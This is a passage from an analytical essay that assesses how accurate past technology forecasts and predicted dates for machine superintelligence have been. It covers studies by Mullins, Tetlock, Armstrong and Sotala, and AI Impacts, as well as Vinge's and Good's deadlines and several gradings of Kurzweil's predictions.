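The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as random guessing, while those for more than twenty years did only slightly better, if at all. Random guessing is a crude baseline because it assumes that the event is equally likely in any year of a 59-year period, and Muehlhauser does not find it convincing. But comparing forecasts across different horizons requires some correction for chance.

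The rule cannot explain why 34% of Mullins's forecasts for 11–20 years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of the long-range forecasts in the earlier study. The most likely cause is the choice of documents. Open Philanthropy picked Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, and many of the forecasts in them concerned population, which changes slowly.

A more lenient definition of success can raise accuracy figures considerably. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments of these forecasts. They counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale, or used one experimentally,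 and they could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as "quite high", at horizons where the Defense Department study had found little success. Part of the reason must be that a tested prototype was enough to count as available. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often buy new weapons only when a war requires them, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from the politics.

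The studies all found that forecasts based on numerical trends did better than forecasts based on expert opinion. In Mullins's sample, 48% of the trend forecasts succeeded, compared with 16% of the expert forecasts. But almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, so we can't tell whether experts in general forecast badly or only the experts in that study did.

Fye and colleagues found that experts' predictions were the most likely to come true at some time, even if the date was wrong, so experts seemed better at saying whether something would happen than when. In Mullins's data, however, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from numerical trends. Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, although the experts' success rate was below the 21% that she calculated for guessing. Her test showed only that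 the experts were not significantly worse than guessing.

Both studies also concluded that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. But an evaluator can measure an error in years only for an event that has happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's sample had no such event. Some of these predicted that a condition would continue, so they have no arrival date. The others include the most premature forecasts, and leaving them out understates forecasters' tendency to predict events too early.

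Computing stands out in most of these samples. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but said their data did not explain why. Kott and Perconti found a strongly significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of technologies for handling information and forecasts of technologies for physical effects. Mullins covered a wider range of subjects and found that forecasts of the economy did worst, with 17 successes out of 91.

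### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study and searched for others, and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is difficult to learn much of value from old forecasting exercises. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is specific enough to be judged wrong, since the level was about 370, but many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, RAND's experts predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. They were right by 1997 if a machine that beats people at chess qualifies, but they expected such machines decades too soon if the term requires general intelligence. The same experts expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether the internet fulfilled that forecast on time depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people,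 millions or billions.

Mullins classed 761 of 769 forecasts as specific enough to assess because her team used a dictionary that gave vague words fixed meanings. "Soon" meant one to five years, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. This made the grading consistent, but some of the precision came from the graders rather than the forecasters. About 41% of the verified forecasts needed moderate or heavy interpretation. The team also excluded statements that something "may" happen and treated "will", "likely" and "probably" as the same prediction, even though they express different levels of confidence.

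Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. One 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers found population figures only for other years. Mullins's team could not verify 326 of its 761 forecasts, and the 2012 Defense Department study verified fewer than half of the 2,279 it extracted. The 35% success rate in Mullins's study would fall to 20% if all the unverified forecasts had failed and rise to 63% if they had all succeeded. The true rate is probably below 35%, because it is easier to document an invention that appeared than to show that nobody produced it.

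People also reprint the predictions that came true and forget the rest, which is why Isaac Asimov's 1964 article about the world of 2014 was in the newspapers fifty years later. Famous hits and blunders are therefore very weak evidence of how accurate forecasts usually are. A systematic sample is better, but it still represents only published forecasts with fairly clear wording and a date that a later researcher could check.

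Muehlhauser adds that the old forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and that nobody recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time. Both gaps make the hit rates above harder to interpret. A 45% success rate is poor if the forecaster claimed 90% but good if the forecaster claimed 20%. It is also unimpressive if polling educated people or extending a trend line would have done as well. Kott and Perconti mention a rare case in which the baseline is obvious, a 1981 forecast of 18 items about mental health care. The forecasters said that nine developments would happen and nine would not, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin for each item would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

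The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. For example, people estimated how likely a given country was to officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with a verifiable test explosion. Other questions were about changes to national borders.

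Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, but did no better on borders. Accuracy declined the further ahead the forecasts were, and it declined faster on topics where expertise had brought no advantage in the short-range forecasts. Some forecasters still had some skill 25 years ahead, which contradicts the view that such forecasts are hopeless.

The evidence for this is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and the measure of expertise was rough. Even good questions about many countries could be tested against only one course of history, so the experts' lead also depended on how a few events turned out. The lead grew when the researchers regraded the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they regraded them as if there had been a nuclear war.

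If a forecast gives probabilities for several horizons, an evaluator can also check whether they are consistent decades before the event is due. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance within T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A forecaster who sees a steady 10% risk every five years should therefore give 41% for 25 years. Someone who gives 10% for both horizons has either contradicted that assumption or expects the risk to end after five years, and an evaluator can ask which. A singularity forecaster need not assume a constant chance, but should be able to explain how it changes.

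### Two verdicts on the same profession

Two writers have looked at the record of futurists and come to opposite conclusions. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted to test a common objection to his view that AI could make this the most important century in history, namely that thoughtful people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research group Arb to grade Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were the "Big Three" of science fiction, and he chose them because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and left out the fiction altogether. These are its results for predictions at least thirty years ahead, with the percentages worked out in two ways:

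| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong | Right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their telephones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

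The engineer and blogger Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one of them had a poor record. The physicist and broadcaster Michio Kaku scored 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Others had made hardly any clear predictions whose dates had passed. Buckminster Fuller, for instance, thought that people would travel by radio because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies.

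Much of the gap comes from the choice of people, though neither Karnofsky nor Luu picked individuals to suit his argument. Karnofsky's rule led to three novelists who made predictions on the side and had no professional need to be startling. Luu's rule led to futurists like Kaku and Kurzweil, who became known for bold claims about the future and whose careers depend on making them.

The treatment of vague predictions has a fairly small effect on the scores. Luu gave the trend-watchers John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler no percentage because too much of what they wrote was vague. Arb kept vague predictions in. Most had no date, and Arb usually assigned these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions, which is a generous method. But counting every ambiguous prediction in the table as wrong would lower the scores by only three to ten points, leaving all three novelists far above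 10%.

The strictness of the grader matters more. Kurzweil claimed that 86% of his predictions had been accurate. An article repeating that claim cited a list of his predictions as evidence, but when Luu graded the list, he found only 7% accurate. Graders can disagree even when they use the same rubric. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models grade one of Asimov's articles with Arb's rubric. Of ten predictions that both Arb and the models had extracted, seven got the same score, and the models were generally harsher.

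Forecasters also get credit for easy predictions. Some of Heinlein's successes were predictions like "no time travel", and Karnofsky finds many of Clarke's unexciting. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but explains that Caplan mostly bets conservatively against other people's rash predictions. A raw percentage rewards this strategy, so Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, from common knowledge to a prescient departure from any trend. This correction is sensible, but the raters worked with hindsight, and the samples become very small. In the strictest category, difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, Asimov had five right, one wrong and four ambiguous. His score is 83% if the ambiguous predictions are excluded and 50% if they count as wrong. Karnofsky reports overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% from two further studies, and rightly notes that they are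 hard to interpret without knowing how challenging the predictions were.

Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether people can make interesting long-range predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right, and treats overconfidence as a separate fault. He thinks Kahn and Wiener did respectably but were overconfident. Luu asks which ways of predicting work. He attributes the failures to applying one big idea, such as exponential progress, to every subject with only a superficial knowledge of it, and to never examining past mistakes. The better predictors, he says, knew their field deeply and learned from their errors. He admits that he chose those better predictors from memory, so his account of what success requires is less well supported than his finding that the famous futurists did badly.

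Luu's sample is the closer match for singularity forecasts based on a general law of accelerating progress, such as Kurzweil's. Karnofsky argues that recent forecasts of advanced AI are more careful than anything in either sample, with surveys of researchers, thousands of hours of analysis and explicit probabilities. This is true and a reason to expect better calibration, but nobody has yet graded forecasts of this kind made thirty years ahead. Karnofsky's claim that even a mixed record justifies taking the possibility seriously is stronger, because it requires only that such forecasts sometimes come true, but a mixed record does not justify confidence in a particular date.

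### From ordinary inventions to an unprecedented event

To use any of these records, an evaluator has to decide which past forecasts a singularity forecast resembles. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes at once, the classes have different success rates, and the data do not determine which class to use. The studies in this section offer at least five:

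| Class of past forecasts | Share that came true on time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and communication, 1967 list | about 80% | Albright |
| Technology, ten years or more ahead | 37% | Mullins |
| The economy, ten years or more ahead | 19% | Mullins |
| Technology, eleven years or more ahead | 14% | Fye and colleagues |
| Heinlein's difficult predictions | 6% | Karnofsky |

A believer can cite the top row, since a singularity would come from computers, and a sceptic can cite the bottom one. Averaging the rows would not help, because the average depends on which rows someone thought to include.

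It is more useful to evaluate each part of a forecast separately. New Space Economy recommends separating technical feasibility, a prototype, operational use, commercial adoption and large economic effects, since a forecast may be right about one stage and wrong about the next. A typical singularity forecast includes claims about the price of computing, what machines will be able to do, and how fast the world economy will then grow. Forecasts of computing prices belong to the class with the best record, while forecasts of economic growth belong to one of the classes with the worst. If the singularity forecast requires all of its claims to be true, it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. A forecaster's thirty-year record of being right about chips is therefore a good reason to trust their forecasts about chips, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts about economic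 output.

Even when the forecast is broken into steps, one step, the intelligence explosion, has no precedent. Albright's explanation for the success of computer forecasts is that a trend continued. That explanation does not apply to an intelligence explosion, in which the trend would give way to something much faster. Tetlock's results do not apply either. He included only questions on which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years, so that a forecaster could start from a known frequency. Countries have acquired nuclear weapons before, for example, but there is no past singularity from which to calculate a frequency.

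Growth became much faster after the start of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so some people would use them as precedents. They show that the pace of history has changed before, but two cases are too few to show that anyone can predict when it will change again, and nobody has a collection of dated forecasts from before either one to grade.

The lack of a precedent does not make a singularity improbable. Every kind of event happens for a first time, and the world can change a great deal in unexpected ways even when few of the inventions people forecast arrive. But the old forecasts are a reason to be less confident in predictions of a singularity. Kahn and Wiener were two of the most respected forecasters of their day and wrote about inventions that engineers could already describe, yet about half of those they called very likely did not arrive within 33 years. Someone who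 is 90% sure of a singularity by a given year is answering a harder question, with no record of similar forecasts, and needs a specific reason to expect to do better.

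## Dates given for machine superintelligence, 1965 to 2012

Two years before Kahn and Wiener published their list, I. J. Good gave a date for a machine more intelligent than any person, and that date has also passed.

### Good's forecast for the twentieth century

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

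The definition supports the first step well. People designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to produce something at least slightly better than itself. But an explosion requires many such steps, and "unquestionably" was too strong because each step may be harder than the last. If the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, the series dies out, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction with an average below one.

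organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces the dated claim, that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They didn't. Good had finished a first draft in April 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, so he was looking almost 38 years ahead. Even the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used would have given him only until about 2012.

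Good's missed forecast counts only slightly against him because his claim was weak. "More probable than not" could mean anything above 50%. If he meant 51%, his Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question. If he meant 75%, it is 0.56. A sceptic who was certain in 1965 that no such machine would appear by 2000 has a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 1 over a 51% forecast, which is the largest ratio possible.

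He also predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Nobody can grade this until such a machine exists, but it looks good so far, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks. His dates became vaguer with time. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) mentions an argument that the machine will arrive "within a few decades", which sets no clear deadline.

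### Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave two deadlines. He first wrote that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023. He then recalled the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and made his own more specific: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." This window is the better forecast to score, though its deadline is seven years later than the first.

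Vinge's forecast still needs a probability. Suppose "surprised" means 10%, half of it for a date before 2005 and half for one after 2030, and spread the other 90% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. The forecast then gives only a 19% chance of reaching the end of 2026 without the event. A sceptic who gave that outcome 90% would now be ahead by nearly 5 to 1. This penalty is heavier than Good's because Vinge made a narrower claim. Under the same assumptions, Vinge would still have to give the event a 73% chance of happening between 2027 and 2030.

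All this assumes that the event has not happened, but whether it has depends on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge allowed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, so on a loose enough reading the event happened before the earliest date he gave.

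| What counts as greater than human intelligence | When it happened | Vinge's window |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a computer outscores any unaided person on written tests | By 1993, in Vinge's opinion | Missed, too late |
| A machine beats the best people at one demanding activity | 1997 at the latest, in chess | Missed, too late |
| A machine outdoes experts at most intellectual work | Arguably by 2026 | Possibly correct |
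| A machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity (Good's definition) | Not yet | Open until the end of 2030 |

People argue about the third reading. The systems of 2026 outperform most specialists on many problems in mathematics and programming, and they work much faster. Vinge called a humanlike mind that merely ran faster "weakly superhuman" and admitted it was hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. Someone who counts the tasks on which the systems beat specialists might say that the event has happened, but anyone who requires one machine to be better at everything can point to what the systems still do badly.

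A more precise criterion would make forecasts easier to evaluate. Open Philanthropy suggested asking when machines could replace workers of median skill in 70% of occupations, at the same cost as a human and after a year's training, but found that forecasts of human-level AI rarely define the capability so precisely. *Broad timelines* proposes thresholds based on effects, such as AI making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the pace of technological progress. One reader replied that people would probably disagree for years about whether AI had crossed such thresholds. The unemployment threshold is clearer than most, but it would be hard to tell at the time whether people had become permanently unemployable.

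Vinge's claims about what follows superhuman intelligence are harder to test than the date he gave for it. In 1993 he wrote that the human era would end "shortly after" it arrived. In notes from 2003, reprinted with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he distinguished a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours from a soft takeoff that lasts decades or perhaps more than a century. If both are possible, no speed of change within a human lifetime can refute him. His claim that superhuman machines would produce still better machines at ever shorter intervals can be checked, however. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, looking back at forecasts from 2020 and 2023, judged that this kind of self-improvement "has barely begun to have effects".

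Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee events beyond the singularity is true by definition if people identify the singularity by the failure of their forecasts. The claim can be tested only if the singularity is defined some other way. Vinge did say that "the superhumanity is the essence", so he can be held to a definition based on superhuman intelligence. He would then be wrong if ordinary forecasts kept working for ten years after everyone agreed that a superhuman machine existed.

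He also named signs that no singularity was coming, which few forecasters do. One was that computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate complex design work. Clock speeds did level off soon after, but total computing power kept growing as engineers put more processors to work in parallel. In the 2003 notes he added what he thought was the strongest objection, that people might have enough hardware and still fail to organise it into a mind. He therefore advised watching large software projects and attempts to apply biological ideas to parallel computers. Neural networks are such an attempt, and their success is evidence for his general view even if his predicted dates turn out to be wrong.

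### The database of 257 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a much larger set of forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Many were not about timing, and some were philosophical, such as the claim that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

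Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the median expert's date if the source was a survey. He used a date for partial or superhuman AI unchanged if the forecaster gave no other. Such choices can shift a date by years. The midpoint of the window in Vinge's essay is 2017, but his phrase "within thirty years" becomes 2008 if read as a range and 2023 if read as a deadline.

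Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor, based on earlier research on when experts perform well. Experts do best at repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and that give quick feedback. The arrival of AI is a unique event, and most people who predict it get no feedback during their careers. The only clearly favourable feature Armstrong and Sotala found was that people expect some errors in such predictions.

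They also distinguished "grind", or steady work, from "insight", or new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take if they are not directly involved in it. It is much harder to predict when new ideas will come, and nobody knew which ones AI would need. Many forecasters had assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, which treats AI as grind without showing that it needs no insight. Vinge also based his date largely on the hardware trend, although he warned that the software would involve many false starts.

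The dates disagreed widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and seven forecasts lay beyond 2100. Human-level AI can first arrive on only one date, so most of these forecasts must be far off. The dates also clustered, with 34 of the 95 (36%) falling 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts (21 of 62) and non-experts (13 of 33) were almost identical in this respect, and inferred that expertise added nothing.

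That comparison was a mistake, as AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, explains in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The group found that the spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached a prediction, but not whether the person was an expert. For 62 predictions, the method was given as "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could be counted as an expert. Good, Kurzweil and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

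Armstrong then recalculated the figures for four groups of people. The table combines his results with medians from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys and other doubtful entries and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65 predictions. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
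|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ, though the last two medians for separate groups come from only six people each. AI Impacts suggests that people who expect AI soon are more likely to choose it as a career, which would make specialists' dates too early, perhaps by decades. But specialists might instead give earlier dates because they are better informed, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

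People who publish predictions are also an unusual group. AI Impacts found that similar people who answered surveys gave dates about a decade later. The gap may have been larger in the field's early years. All six public predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, but when Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the 1970s, their median answer was 50 years. Michie offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so the true median may have been lower. The famous early failures therefore reflect who made public predictions more than what researchers believed.

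Armstrong and Sotala also compared the fifteen forecasts that had already failed by 2012 with the whole database. They found that the failed forecasts had predicted similar waits for AI, which suggested to them that forecasts whose dates had not yet passed shared the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection effect in this comparison. A forecast from 1993 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than about twenty years, so short forecasts are bound to be overrepresented among the failures.

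Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted that AI would arrive in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three of the 1980 dates have failed, two of the 1990 dates and one of the 2000 dates. Half of these failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts were. If forecasters never changed their habits, the failed forecasts should have shorter time spans, on average, than the full set. A close match between the two averages would suggest that habits had changed.

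AI Impacts avoided this problem by directly comparing predictions made before and after 2000, and its results give Armstrong and Sotala some support. The waits until the predicted dates were distributed similarly in both groups, and the largest gap between the two curves was about 15 percentage points, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. But the comparison is little help with longer trends, because the bulk of the predictions date from a single span of about twenty years.

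### Dates that keep receding

Critics of AI forecasts still often make the charge Platt made to Vinge, that the date is always about twenty years away and so nobody should believe the next one. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who expected machines to do any work a man can do by 1985, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave a date of 2010 in 1988. The pattern has continued since the database ended, with most of the medians in *Timelines to Transformative AI* falling 10 to 40 years ahead.

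But these forecasts come mostly from different people, so a series of "twenty years" predictions may include nobody who ever changed a date. Vinge kept his range of dates when he reconsidered it in 2003. People who think AI is twenty years away also have more reason to write about it than people who think it is two centuries away.

Even a single person who says "twenty years" for decades may be reasoning correctly. Suppose AI has the same chance h of arriving in every year. The chance of n years without it is (1 − h)^n, and the median wait is the n at which this falls to one half:

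n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

If the yearly chance h is 3.4%, the median wait n is 20 years. The formula doesn't include how long people have already waited, so after ten years without superintelligence the median wait is still 20 years and the median date is ten years later. The same is true of the decay of a radioactive atom with a half-life of 20 years. The chance of ten years without superintelligence is 0.966^10, or about 71%, so this forecaster considered them likely.

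A long enough period without machine superintelligence is evidence against an annual chance of 3.4%. Sixty such years have a probability of about 13% at that rate and 55% at 1% a year, so its absence from 1960 to 2020 favors the 1% rate by more than 4 to 1. A reasonable forecaster is unsure of the rate and should lower their estimate as more years pass without superintelligence.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how to do this. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success next year, after n years of failure, is 1/(n + 2). That gives 50% for the very first year of research, which Davidson considers far too high. If one starts instead with a first-year chance of 1/X, the version he prefers gives 1/(n + X) after n failures. With X at 21, the median wait starts at 20 years and grows by one year for every quiet year. Here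 is how three people who gave 2020 as their median date in 2000 would revise it if nothing happened:

| Forecaster | In 2000 | In 2010 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks to the original date | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Keeps the yearly chance at 3.4% | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Lowers the yearly chance by Davidson's rule | 2020 | 2040 | 2060 |

Forecasters who treat each year without superintelligence as evidence postpone their predicted dates fastest. A receding date therefore does not prove that a forecaster has failed to learn, and a date that recedes by exactly one year per year may mean that the forecaster has learned too little.

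Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years or increases in computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so more attempts would fit into each year, and his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% using working years and 15% using computing power. He settled on about 8% overall, deliberately leaving out evidence about how close AI systems already were. Such evidence can bring forecast dates closer, and survey medians since 2016 have sometimes moved earlier.

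Someone with good grounds for thinking that AI has a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give a median date twenty years away. Someone who says "twenty years" out of habit will give the same date, so the dates alone cannot distinguish the two. Probabilities for nearer dates would help, since a steady 3.4% a year implies a 16% chance within five years and 29% within ten. Someone who says AI is almost impossible within ten years, and ten years later still says it is twenty years away, has contradicted the first forecast or changed the theory, and should be able to explain what changed.

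Predictions about other technologies would also help. If someone gives each of ten unrelated inventions a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the probability that none arrives in ten years is only 3%, so that result would be good evidence that the person's rates are too high. It would also help to know in advance which milestones would make the forecaster raise or lower the rate, and then to check whether the rate changes when they occur or fail to occur. MIRI's database contains little of this information. As AI Impacts notes, the similarity of forecasts over time is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because some reasonable distributions look the same after time has passed.

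### Predicting the event within one's own lifetime

Good turned 84 in the last month of the twentieth century, and Vinge would have turned 86 in 2030, so both men's deadlines fell close to the end of a long life. Many people suspect that such forecasts follow this pattern. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, formulated the suspicion as the Maes-Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium. The law states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the predictor's lifetime. The supposed motive is a wish to escape death, since a superintelligent machine might work out how to copy a human mind into a computer.

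Kelly named the law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In 1993 Maes gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted such copying, or uploading. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the predicted dates matched the years when the predictors would turn seventy. Kelly later collected predictions of the singularity and found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. This supports the law only weakly, because half is not a majority and few people live to 100.

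The weaker of the two claims, that predicted dates fall within the predictor's lifetime, would prove little even if it were true. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 can guess twenty years, or any other period under forty, without wishful thinking. The claim also does not hold in MIRI's data. Armstrong's first write-up, *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, includes a check by Kaj Sotala, who assumed a life expectancy of 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 did not. With only each person's earliest prediction included, the count was 19 against 27. The sample leaned towards late dates, because Sotala included people of unknown age if they would obviously be dead by the date they gave, but it shows no sign of a strong tendency to predict dates within one's own lifetime.

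The claim that predicted dates cluster near the predictor's death has little support. Armstrong and Sotala tested 55 predictions and found that only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If people aimed for the end of their lives, the predicted wait would also fall steadily with age, from about fifty years for a 30-year-old to about twenty for a 60-year-old. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). Good and Vinge fit the pattern, but it mostly disappears in the larger set of predictions.

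AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that the law may still hold for uploading, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI could. Maes's observations were about uploading, so they may have been right, but she did not keep the data.

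## Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Most of the forecasts in MIRI's database give one date for one event, so an evaluator has a single outcome to score. In the 1990s, however, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the theory behind his singularity date to make more than a hundred predictions about life in 2009 and about a hundred more for 2019. People have since given him scores ranging from 7% to 94%, and much of the gap comes from their different counting rules.

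### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that the capacity and price-performance of information technology grow exponentially and predictably, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he traces the price of computation back to the 1890 US census and finds smooth progress through two world wars and the Great Depression. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it reaches its limits, but the next one takes over in time to keep the overall trend exponential. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, for example, they had a strong reason to develop something else, and transistors took over, followed by integrated circuits. Kurzweil thinks the growth rate itself is rising, because engineers use the latest computers to design the next ones.

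Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns only to information technology. He excludes razors, for example, which went from one blade to four and haven't kept doubling. But he thinks the law began to apply to medicine once scientists could read the human genome. He doesn't claim to predict which company will win a market or when peace will come to the Middle East.

Kurzweil uses this law to predict two dates. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it cannot tell it from a person, and he has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* puts the singularity in 2045. By his calculation, the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. He reached both dates by extending the curves for computing hardware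 and assuming that researchers will learn how the brain works and copy its methods in software.

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two dates have passed, and he based the predictions for them on the same law he used to forecast the singularity. Those predictions are therefore the best available test of his method.

### Six gradings

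Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. The science journalist John Rennie reported this reply in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). By October Kurzweil had counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and gave reasons for each verdict, sometimes citing his own companies' products as evidence.

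In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who had also analysed the MIRI database, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people answered Armstrong's own appeal, and a second group worked through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for volunteering. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and received ratings from 34 people, 24 of whom rated every statement.

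In the wider study of futurists, Luu counted 4 of 59 predictions by Kurzweil as correct, or 7%. Luu took the predictions from a Wikipedia list that drew on several of Kurzweil's books, and excluded those too vague to judge.

| Graders | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
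| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 66% |
| Luu | 59 for various dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The table counts "essentially correct" and "weakly true" as right, and "weakly false" as wrong. Partially correct and undecided cases make up the rest.

The score Kurzweil gave his own predictions for 2009 fell by eight percentage points between January and October 2010, although 2009 was already over. In October he divided the text into predictions differently and was more willing to call a prediction only partially correct. The scores from the two groups of volunteers in 2013 also differed by twelve points, and each statement received few ratings. Luu counts about 500 ratings from Armstrong's group, or roughly three per statement.

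The 2020 grading is more solid, with 3,078 ratings out of a possible 3,570. Just over half of the ratings were "false", the worst mark on the scale. Luu objects that this is a share of ratings, not of predictions, and notes that only 3 of the 105 statements had an average rating that rounds to "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the scale, so it also lowers the number of clear failures, to 32. By either method, clear failures far outnumber clear successes.

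### The word "common"

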